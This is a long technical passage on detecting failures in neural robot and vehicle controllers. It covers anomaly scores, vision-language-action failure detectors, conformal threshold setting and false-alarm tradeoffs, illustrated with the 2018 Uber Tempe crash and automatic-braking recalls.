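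A density model estimates how common an input is in the normal data and gives rare inputs a high score. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested several such scores on robots that had learned from human demonstrations. Its framework, FAIL-Detect, needs only successful runs. The best of its scores, logpZO, uses a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into numbers that follow a standard bell curve. An ordinary observation produces numbers near the middle of the curve, while an unusual one tends to produce numbers far from it. The score is the sum of the squares of these numbers. With only two numbers, for example, 0.5 and −1 would score 1.25, and 3 and −4 would score 25.

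Another score in the test, random network distillation, uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its outputs using only data from successful runs. The copy is less accurate on data unlike those runs, so the difference between the two outputs serves as the score.

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 rollouts each, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 50 rollouts each. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures that raised an alarm and the share of successes that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. With the best detection score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. No detection score was best in every setting, so a user who had to choose one in advance would do somewhat worse.

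The detectors did worse when the real robot faced something new, such as a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, or a spill to wipe up with a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, most detectors flagged most of these rollouts, in some cases including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that the successful runs were often slow and jerky, and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. But wiping up a spill slowly with a green towel doesn't break any operating bound. Separate thresholds for the new conditions are meant to reduce these false alarms, but setting them requires successful runs in each condition.

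### Unfamiliar activity inside the network

A detector that uses only the controller's inputs has no information about how the controller processes them. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls this the main criticism of SelfOracle, whose autoencoder is connected to the driving network only in that both learned from the same images. The driving network may still err on an image that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

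*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) considers an aircraft that lands by camera. An image can look valid and the network can output a number with high confidence even when the internal features its good predictions depend on are absent. The paper proposes checking for those features and discarding the output if they are missing.

Older methods record which internal values are normal. Each neuron in a network outputs a number, its activation. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines two such methods. One of them, the Gaussian monitor, stores a range for each neuron that contains about 95% of its values on normal data. With 100 independent neurons, the chance that all are in range on normal data is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the monitor raises an alarm only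 when too many are outside.

Separate ranges don't capture how the neurons vary together. Suppose the oven's network has two neurons, A and B. During preheating, A is near 1 and B is near 5, and during baking these values are swapped. If both neurons output 5, each is in its usual range, but this combination never occurred in training. The second method, Outside the Box, groups the recorded values into clusters and draws a box around each, so it rejects this combination. The combined monitor calculates the 95% ranges separately for each cluster.

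Hashemi and colleagues tested the monitors on networks that classify images, which are simpler to test than controllers. They set the thresholds so that 90% of correctly classified images passed. On small photos of objects such as planes and birds, the combined monitor caught 21.7% of the network's mistakes, compared with 10.8% for the original Gaussian monitor. Flagging a random 10% of the images would have caught about 10% of the mistakes, so the original monitor was hardly better than chance. On German traffic signs, an easier set, the combined monitor caught 49.9% and the original 41.1%.

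### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of values is from the average, relative to how much the values normally vary. For a list of features *x*, its square is

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average of each feature in the normal data, and *Σ* is the covariance of the features. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average, as in the familiarity score for the oven's commands.

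Take two unrelated features with an average of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The formula becomes

*d*² = *x*₁² / 4 + *x*₂² / 0.25.

The point (2, 0) scores 1, and the point (0, 2) scores 16. Both are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the second feature rarely varies that much.

The covariance also accounts for correlation between features. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the point (1, 1) scores about 1.05 and the point (1, −1) scores 20. Neither value in the second point is unusual on its own, but the features normally rise and fall together, so one is rarely high while the other is low.

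In the test by Hashemi and colleagues, a score of this kind caught 24.2% of the mistakes on the photos of objects, slightly more than the combined monitor. But because it treats the normal data as a single cloud, it can miss abnormal points that lie between clusters. In the example of neurons A and B, the average of the two clusters is (3, 3), which scores zero even though the neurons never produced anything close to it.

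### Disagreement between outputs

The patent from Apex Artificial Intelligence Industries describes comparing the outputs of two near-identical networks. Researchers usually make the copies differ on purpose, for example by starting their training from different random weights. The copies then tend to agree on inputs similar to the training data and disagree elsewhere. The standard deviation of their outputs can serve as the score.

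Suppose five copies of the oven's network output 258, 260, 261, 259 and 262 degrees for a loaf of bread, with a standard deviation of 1.4 degrees. For a dish unlike any in training, they output 180, 300, 240, 350 and 210, with a standard deviation of 62 degrees. The average of the second group is 256, an ordinary command that a range check would accept. Measuring this disagreement requires training and running five networks.

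Many robot controllers start each plan from random noise, so a detector can get several plans from one network by running it repeatedly. Training one network takes less compute than training several, but the repeated runs are still slow. The detector can also raise false alarms, because two different plans can both be good. For example, if a robot has to stack one of five cups into another, half of its plans might head for the red cup and half for the blue one.

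A detector can also compare plans made at different times. A robot controller often plans many movements ahead, carries out the first few and then makes a new plan, so successive plans overlap. If they keep contradicting each other, the controller may be failing. STAC, a score used in the Sentinel system in Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), compares each batch of plans with the previous batch. When Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 plans per step, each score took 1.45 seconds, which is too slow for a robot that needs several decisions a second. A logpZO score took about 0.04 seconds.

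### VLA-FAIL

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The detector combines a score for the network's internals with a score for its successive plans. It needs only one plan per step and no recordings of failures.

The first score, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), reads the features just before the network's final layer. The network has a separate list of 1,024 features for each movement in the plan. After training the controller, the researchers run it once over its training data and calculate the average *μ*ᵢ and the covariance *Σ*ᵢ for each position *i* in the plan. While the robot works, the score is the largest distance at any position:

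LLMD = maxᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)ᵀ (*Σ*ᵢ + *λI*)⁻¹ (*f*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ).

Here *f*ᵢ is the current list of features for that position, and *λI* is a tiny term added to keep the calculation stable. The random noise at the start of each plan would also change the features, so the detector always uses the same noise to calculate them. When Seligmann and colleagues used one average and one covariance for all positions instead of separate ones for each, the score became less accurate on nearly every task.

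The second score, action chunk consistency (ACC), measures how much the new plan differs from the old one where they overlap. Let *p*(*t*, *i*) be the position of the robot's hand along one axis at movement *i* of plan *t*. Each plan has *H* movements, of which the robot carries out *R* before it plans again. For one axis, the unsmoothed score is

*r*(*t*) = (1 / *v*) × the average of |*p*(*t* − 1, *R* + *i*) − *p*(*t*, *i*)| for *i* from 1 to *H* − *R*.

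The full score averages this over the three axes. The divisor *v* is the distance between the highest and lowest positions in the overlapping part of the new plan, with a small minimum so that the score doesn't become extremely large when the robot is standing still.

Suppose the old plan put the hand at 10, 12 and 14 cm over the next three movements, and the new plan puts it at 10, 11 and 12 cm. The average difference is 1 cm and *v* is 2 cm, so the score is 0.5. In a faster movement, the old plan might be 10, 20 and 30 cm and the new one 10, 19 and 28 cm. The average difference is again 1 cm, but *v* is 18 cm, so the score is only 0.06. Dividing by *v* accounts for the fact that a centimetre matters more when the robot is carefully placing a block than when it is reaching across the table.

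A robot can change its plan for a good reason, so ACC reacts only to repeated changes. Each smoothed score is mostly the previous one:

*s*(*t*) = 0.9 *s*(*t* − 1) + 0.1 *r*(*t*).

If *r* jumps from 0 to 1 for a single plan, *s* rises only to 0.1 and then fades. If *r* stays at 1, *s* passes 0.5 at the seventh plan. The smoothing prevents some false alarms but delays detection. LLMD has no smoothing and often reacts earlier.

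VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score reaches its threshold. Conformal calibration sets the thresholds from the scores of successful runs.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector on two controllers, π0.5, which has 3.6 billion parameters, and X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion. Both learned six tasks on a real robot arm from 100 demonstrations each:

- **Blocks:** stack one small wooden block on another.
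- **Drawer:** open a drawer, put all the red cubes in and close it.
- **Cups:** stack one of several cups into another.
- **Kitchen:** take the lid off a toy pot, move a carrot from the pan to the pot, replace the lid and put the pan in the sink.
- **Stack T:** stand a T-shaped object upright and balance another on top.
- **Mixer:** open a toy mixer, put in the cup of the colour named in the instruction and close it.

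Each controller ran roughly 80 rollouts per task, about 50 in familiar set-ups and 30 in altered ones, for example with objects in new places or new colours. The controllers succeeded in between 21% and 72% of rollouts, depending on the task. Every rollout ran for the full time, even if the robot had already finished, so that a detector could not recognise failures by their length.

With thresholds from 20 successful runs, the detectors caught these shares of the failures:

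| Task and controller | ACC alone | LLMD alone | Either score | Successful runs with a false alarm (either score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 47% | 7% | 52% | 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 40% | 96% | 96% | 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Cups, X-VLA | 94% | 44% | 96% | 8% |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 89% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
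| Stack T, X-VLA | 89% | 87% | 89% | 0% |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 90% | 89% | 92% | 17% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

The table omits Cups with π0.5, because the paper prints the same figures for both controllers there, probably by mistake.

LLMD missed nearly all the failures on Blocks, and on Kitchen with π0.5. In these tasks, the robot tended to make fast, jerky movements when it was in trouble, which ACC detects well. ACC missed more than half of the failures on Drawer with X-VLA. Seligmann and colleagues found that LLMD tends to do better when a robot keeps retrying the same movement or falls back on a standard movement that doesn't fit the scene. In both cases, successive plans can still agree with each other.

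Both scores did poorly on Mixer with π0.5. The paper names two kinds of failure that both scores can miss: stopping confidently and ignoring the instruction. For example, a robot told to put the purple cup in the mixer might smoothly put the yellow one in instead. Both scores can miss this error because the scene is familiar and the plans are consistent.

These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds, because one odd run among the 20 can raise a threshold enough that the detector misses many failures. The researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all possible thresholds. Precision is the share of alarms that were for real failures, and recall is the share of failures that raised an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1, and a useless one scores about the same as the failure rate. On Kitchen with π0.5, where 53% of runs failed, ACC scored 0.99 and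 LLMD 0.62. The combination scored 0.74, because it raises an alarm whenever either score does and so includes the false alarms of both. In about 9,600 simulated rollouts per controller, ACC alone was also slightly more accurate than the combination, although the combination gave earlier alarms with X-VLA.

The reason to combine the scores is that nobody knows in advance which one will suit a new task. VLA-FAIL adds little running time, 3 milliseconds to X-VLA's 136 and 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77. Seligmann and colleagues warn that it gives no formal guarantee and isn't enough on its own for a robot working near people.

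### Learning from labelled failures

VLA-FAIL and FAIL-Detect learn what success looks like and flag departures from it as possible failures. A detector can also learn from examples of both success and failure. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) plotted a VLA's internal features and found that failing runs ended up in the same region even when the tasks differed. One run moved into this region when the robot dropped a pot.

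SAFE feeds the features from the VLA's last layer into a small network of one or two layers. In one version, this network gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the sum of the values so far. Training pushes the score up in runs that failed and down in runs that succeeded. A person only has to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when the failure began.

The main test was on tasks that the detector hadn't seen in training. Gu and colleagues measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, where 50% is chance. Averaged over the simulated tests, the results on new tasks were:

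| Score | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| SAFE (version that adds up the steps) | 78.0% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded features | 73.9% |
| Consistency of successive single plans | 73.7% |
| logpZO | 71.0% |
| Spread of ten sampled plans | 70.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.5% |

SAFE's lead is only about four percentage points. The scores based on distance and density also used labelled failures in this comparison, because they subtracted a run's distance to past failures from its distance to past successes. Sampling ten plans made two of the controllers 1.5 and 2.2 times slower, while SAFE took less than a millisecond.

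Using one label for a whole run creates a problem. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, avoid this by comparing only the highest score in each run. For a failed run and a successful run, the training penalty is

max(0, *m* − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

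where *m* is a margin. With a margin of 0.5 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2, so training pushes the two scores further apart. The detector can work out for itself which moment of the failed run deserves the high score. A second penalty encourages the score to stay high after its sharpest rise.

On new tasks with a real robot arm, this detector reached a balanced accuracy of 91% in one group of tasks and 97% in another, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE and 68% and 63% for the Mahalanobis distance. In simulation with another controller, the Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones, which is practically chance. That is a serious weakness in a general-purpose robot, which will often be given new tasks. These results don't directly contradict those of VLA-FAIL, which changed the scene but used only tasks the controller had trained on.

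The disadvantage of labelled failures is the effort of collecting them. For its real-robot test, SAFE used 780 runs, 30 successful and 30 failed for each of 13 tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a newer detector that also predicts the type of failure, so that the robot can choose a suitable correction. It learns from the part of a run before the failure, which improved early detection by up to 30% over the best other learned detector at the same false-alarm rate. The project released 3,180 annotated runs. VLA-FAIL, in comparison, needs the demonstrations that the controller was trained on, about an hour of processing and some successful runs to set the thresholds.

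Whether it is practical to collect real failures depends on the machine. A robot arm can drop 390 toy blocks with little loss except somebody's time. An oven maker could burn a few hundred meals, but a carmaker can't collect hundreds of real crashes and would have to simulate them. Xu and colleagues add that no collection can include every kind of failure and that a detector trained on some kinds may miss others.

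### A strange command may be safe and a familiar one may not

Reconstruction error, density and Mahalanobis distance measure how unusual something is. Disagreement measures how much the outputs vary, and SAFE and its successors predict whether the robot will fail at its task. None of the scores above directly measures whether a command breaks an operating bound.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging detectors by whether they catch the network's wrong outputs. They argue that researchers often judge detectors by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs, and that a detector can excel at this and still give a false impression of safety. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise argues that, in aircraft that land by camera, a network can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly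 and fail on familiar ones, so unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to errors.

In an invented example for the oven, 50 of 1,000 bakes involve dishes unlike any in the training data, and the air passes 250 °C in two of those 50. It also passes 250 °C in one ordinary bake, because a dish rests against the probe. A perfect detector of unfamiliar dishes would raise 50 alarms, 48 of them false, and would miss the breach in the ordinary bake. A better autoencoder couldn't improve these numbers, because the detector already identifies unfamiliar dishes perfectly.

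A wrong output doesn't necessarily breach a limit. For example, a heater command can be slightly too low for baking bread but still within bounds. Task failure is even less closely tied to danger, since a robot can fill its tray correctly after swinging an arm too fast past a person. If developers label training runs by their result, the detector learns to treat that dangerous swing as part of a good run.

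FAIL-Detect, VLA-FAIL, SAFE and Hide-and-Seek all judge runs by whether the robot completed its task, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the same methods would predict breaches of an operating bound. A maker could instead use SAFE's method with each run labelled by whether it broke a bound. The score would then predict breaches, provided the training runs included enough of them.

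### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The argument for using these scores anyway is that a rule covers only the hazards that somebody identified. In the test by Xu and colleagues, one controller failed in many ways at the simple task of putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out early or late, landed at various angles or never left the table. FAIL-Detect flagged such failures without being given a list of them. Its scores often jumped when something visibly went wrong, for example when the gripper lost its hold.

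The plastic trays left in the oven are a similar case. If the oven had a camera, an autoencoder trained on pictures of empty and normally filled ovens would probably reconstruct the trays badly and could raise an alarm before the heating started, even if no one at the company had thought of plastic. Without the camera, neither a learned detector nor a rule could detect the trays.

Learned scores can also warn before a limit is reached. Gu and colleagues asked people to mark when each failed run went wrong, and found that SAFE sometimes raised its alarm before that point. SelfOracle's test suggested at most six seconds of warning. A car at 30 m/s travels 180 m in that time, almost three times the distance it needs to stop when braking at 7 m/s². A detector might give that much warning of thickening fog, but not of a ladder that falls off a lorry 30 m ahead, since every earlier image shows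 an ordinary road.

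## Thresholds, false alarms and missed events

A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. A good score separates most dangerous runs from harmless ones, but there are nearly always some runs of both kinds with similar scores. For those runs, the threshold determines whether the detector raises false alarms or misses dangerous events.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical oven records 10,000 bakes with the alarm disconnected, and the air passes 250 °C in 100 of them. The score is the predicted air temperature one minute ahead. Because the prediction is sometimes a few degrees off, it stays below 250 before some breaches. With invented figures, the results at five thresholds might be:

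| Threshold | Breaches caught | Missed events | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 °C | 100 | 0 | 1,900 | 5% |
| 240 °C | 98 | 2 | 600 | 14% |
| 245 °C | 90 | 10 | 120 | 43% |
| 250 °C | 70 | 30 | 15 | 82% |
| 255 °C | 40 | 60 | 1 | 98% |

A lower threshold catches more breaches but also interrupts more good bakes. Changing the threshold only chooses between these trade-offs, while a more accurate model of the oven could improve the results at every threshold.

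To choose a row, the maker has to compare the cost of false alarms with the cost of missed events. If a false alarm spoils a meal worth €5 and a missed event ruins a door seal worth €200, a threshold of 245 costs 10 × 200 + 120 × 5 = €2,600, the lowest total of the five. If a missed event can also start a fire, and the maker puts the average cost of a missed event at €2,000, the best threshold for the same detector is 240, with a total of €7,000 compared with €20,600 at 245.

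### Rare events

In those recordings, 1 bake in 100 led to a breach. A good oven would have far fewer breaches. Suppose that only 100 bakes in a million lead to a breach, and that the detector catches 99% of the breaches and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other bakes. It then raises 99 real alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so only about 1 in 100 alarms is real.

In general, if *p* is the share of uses with a real event, *d* the share of events that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

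*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. Raising *d* from 99% to 100% adds only one real alarm per million uses. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.01% reduces false alarms to about 100, so half of all alarms are real.

A household that uses this oven twice a week would get a false alarm about once a year and a real one about once a century. One interruption a year would be a minor nuisance, but the family would come to assume that every alarm is false and would probably ignore a real one.

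### Frequent checks

A detector on a car or robot may run many times a second, so even a low false-alarm rate per check can produce many alarms. At 20 checks a second, there are 72,000 checks in an hour. If 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm and the checks are independent, the detector gives about 7 false alarms an hour. To get one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the rate per check would have to be 1 in 72 million.

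Successive checks are rarely independent, because the camera image or sensor reading hardly changes in a twentieth of a second. If low sun dazzles the camera for a second, 20 checks in a row may go wrong. At the same average of 7.2 wrong checks an hour, a batch of 20 would occur about every 2.8 hours, and the driver would experience each batch as one alarm.

A maker who wants to know the number of alarms per hour has to run the machine for many hours and count them. If false alarms occur at a constant average rate, the machine has to run for about 3,000 hours without one before the maker can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours.

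### Setting a threshold from successful runs

The oven's table required recordings of 100 breaches, which most makers can't collect. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from successful runs alone, given a target false alarm rate on successful runs. FAIL-Detect, SAFE and VLA-FAIL all use a form of it.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, apply the basic form to a robot that performs practice tasks for surgery. Their score measures how far the latest camera image departs from what normally follows the preceding images and commands. They set the threshold like this:

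1. Collect *N* successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector.
2. Compute the score throughout each rollout and keep only the highest value, the peak score.
3. Sort the peak scores from the lowest, *s*₍₁₎, to the highest, *s*₍*N*₎.
4. Choose *α*, the acceptable share of successful rollouts with a false alarm.
5. Set the threshold to *λ* = *s*₍*k*₎, where *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

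Huang and colleagues used 19 rollouts for each task and a target of 5%. This gives *k* = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peak scores.

This works because a new successful rollout's peak is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th when compared with the other 19, provided all 20 rollouts come from the same conditions. The new rollout raises a false alarm only if its peak is the highest, and the chance of that is 1 in 20, or 5%. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector computes the score, so it holds for a poor score as well as a good one.

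The number of rollouts limits how low the target can be. With 18 rollouts and a target of 5%, *k* is 19, but there are only 18 scores. A target of 1% takes at least 99 successful rollouts, and the 0.01% that the oven needed takes 9,999. Extra rollouts also make the threshold less dependent on one odd run. With 39 rollouts and a target of 5%, for example, the threshold is the second-highest peak.

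The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 rollouts the researchers might have collected. A particular set may happen to contain only smooth runs, which makes the threshold too low. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 peaks fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. A hospital that calibrated one robot once could not tell from those 19 runs whether its threshold was too low.

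### Results on the surgical robot

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks. Two were in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two were on a real robot with synthetic tissue (pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube). The test included 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts. The researchers caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by opening the gripper or adding blood droplets to the camera image.

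Two cameras watched each rollout, and each had its own threshold:

| Camera | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot's wrist | 306 of 320 (95.6%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| Fixed above the workspace | 148 of 320 (46.2%) | 0 of 80 |

Both thresholds came from the same formula with the same target, and both kept the false alarm rate within 5% in this test. But with the fixed camera, the detector missed more than half of the failures. The formula can't limit the number of missed failures because it uses no data on failures.

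A lower threshold would hardly have improved detection with the fixed camera. When the researchers later picked, for each task, the threshold that allowed false alarms in 5% of the successful test runs, the share of failures caught rose only to 48.8%. The fixed camera probably gives too distant a view of the instrument's tip, where most problems start.

The wrist camera's results are very good, though it caught 98.7% of staged failures but only 87.8% of those that arose naturally. There were two false alarms in only 80 successful rollouts, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 8.7%. When Huang and colleagues trained the detector four times from different starting points, it caught 93.4% of failures on average, with false alarms in 4.7% of successful rollouts.

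A general-purpose vision-language model, used without calibrating its answers, was about as good at detecting robot failures as raising alarms at random. From the wrist camera's video, it reported a failure in 17.8% of the failed rollouts and 16.2% of the successful ones.

Four out of five rollouts in this test were failures, so 306 of the wrist camera's 308 alarms were real. If the robot failed in only 1 of 1,000 operations, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 1 in 27 alarms would be real.

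### When conditions change

The guarantee applies to false alarms in new successful runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs together would not change the probabilities. A different lamp in the operating theatre or a different type of tissue can shift all the scores, and then a new run is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The green towel that set off many alarms in the test by Xu and colleagues is an example.

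Scores can also fall under the new conditions. This reduces false alarms, but failures may stay below the threshold too, and nobody would notice them until one did some damage.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a detector for such changes. They started with SAFE, a detector whose threshold varies during a run because normal scores are higher in some phases of a task than in others. They ran the controller on altered versions of the robot's tasks, adding distracting objects, changing the background or rewording the instruction. They then used both the altered and the ordinary runs to train the detector and set its thresholds.

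The tests covered simulated robots and a real robot arm, under changes that included clutter and new objects. One of the measures was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), with 1 as the best possible result:

| Controller | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
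| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four tests, but with π0 on the real arm, both did worse than a detector that always raises an alarm. That detector's F1 score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of those runs failed, and a constant alarm gets a high F1 when failures are that common. The reported scores are also averages over nine false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%, most of which few users would accept. They show that altered runs help, but they give little indication of how the detector would perform if few false alarms were allowed.

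The calibration sets were also small. For π0 on the real arm, they contained 14 successful ordinary runs and 9 successful altered ones. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee and that detection may still get worse under changes the altered runs don't include. A designer who uses the method has to guess which changes the robot will meet, much as someone writing a rule has to guess the hazards.

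### Waiting for several bad readings

A detector can avoid some false alarms by waiting until several scores in a row pass the threshold. If the checks are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of *f*, the chance that *n* particular checks in a row all give false alarms is *fⁿ*. At 20 checks a second and a rate of 1 in 10,000, requiring two in a row cuts false alarms from about 7 an hour to about one every 1,400 hours, and adds a delay of only 0.05 seconds.

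Real disturbances last longer than one check, which makes the improvement much smaller. Suppose each false reading has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Requiring two in a row then removes only 10% of the false alarms. Removing 99% of them requires 45 readings in a row, which delays every real alarm by 2.2 seconds. A car at 30 m/s covers 66 m in that time, slightly more than its braking distance at 7 m/s².

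Waiting for more evidence can also cause missed events. If a real failure pushes the score above the threshold in 90% of readings, independently each time, the chance that five particular readings in a row are all above it is only 59%. A more tolerant rule, which needs any three of the last five readings to be above the threshold, has a 99% chance of raising an alarm on the same five readings. The smoothing in VLA-FAIL is another way of waiting.

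### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had a built-in wait before emergency braking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the vehicle's records:

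| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The system predicts that she will stay out of the car's path. |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The system predicts a collision that it can no longer steer around. It suppresses braking. |
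| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ends. An alert sounds, and the system starts a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The human operator takes the steering wheel. |

Uber's system held back the brakes whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. This delay, which Uber called "action suppression", lasted one second or until the operator took over. Meanwhile, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

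In Tempe, the wait used up 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds before impact, but removing it would have achieved little by itself. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the wait began. If the car had started braking then, with jerk limited to 5 m/s³, it would still have reached that point at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and braking of up to 7 m/s², the speed would have been about 23 mph. These rough estimates ignore the brakes' response time.

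The system had already lost time before that because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software that kept those positions and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and didn't hit her.

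The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator was streaming a video on a phone. The NTSB lists Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing factors. It accepts that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable, because false alarms are expected in a system under development. But Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Each of these decisions made the car more dependent on the operator.

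Uber later gradually shortened the suppression and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance of one at 45 mph, so it less often has to brake hard on weak evidence.

### Braking without need

Unnecessary braking can also cause crashes. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 cars and light trucks in the United States because their collision-avoidance system could brake earlier than drivers expected. Hyundai's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), describes the camera software as "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending crash. Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely behind ran into the Hyundai, allegedly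 causing four injuries.

Hyundai's remedy is new software that changes when the system acts and at what distance from the vehicle ahead, which in effect moves a threshold. The filing gives no figures for the collisions that the system prevents with the old or new settings, so readers cannot tell from it whether the change reduces protection. Neither this filing nor the report on the Tempe crash attributes the problem to a neural network, but designers of a detector for a neural controller face the same tradeoff between acting too early and acting too late.

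The harm from a false alarm depends on how the machine reacts and what is behind the machine. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) adds that the cars generally stayed in their lanes with little risk of a rear-end collision. After software updates, reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. False activations in heavy trucks have a worse record. When NHTSA stepped up an investigation into emergency braking in Daimler trucks, it had 347 incidents on file, 24 of which involved a crash or fire.

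The same system can also brake when it shouldn't and fail to brake when it should. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), NHTSA proposes to give large carmakers until September 2031 to meet a stricter standard for emergency braking. In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Moving the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other, so carmakers need better sensors or software to tell real obstacles from harmless ones.

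### Counting time as well as accuracy

In most of the tests so far, an alarm in a failed run counts as a success however late it comes. Huang and colleagues instead recorded when each failure started and counted an alarm only if the score was above the threshold at that time or later. Except for failures staged in simulation, the starting time was the average of three people's judgements. They measured the delay by replaying the recordings in real time, and included the detector's computing time. With the wrist camera, the delay averaged 0.98 seconds, ranging from 0.07 seconds for blood on the camera image to 3.44 seconds when objects in the needle task started in unusual positions.

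An average delay leaves out the failures that a detector missed, so it can make a worse detector look better. Suppose detector A catches nine of ten failures after 0.3 seconds and the tenth after 8 seconds, while detector B catches eight of them after 0.5 seconds and misses the other two. A's average delay is 1.07 seconds and B's is 0.5. But if an alarm is useful only within one second, A succeeds in nine cases and B in eight. The share of all failures with an alarm before a deadline counts late alarms and missed failures in the same way. The maker has to set this deadline based on how quickly the fallback can act.

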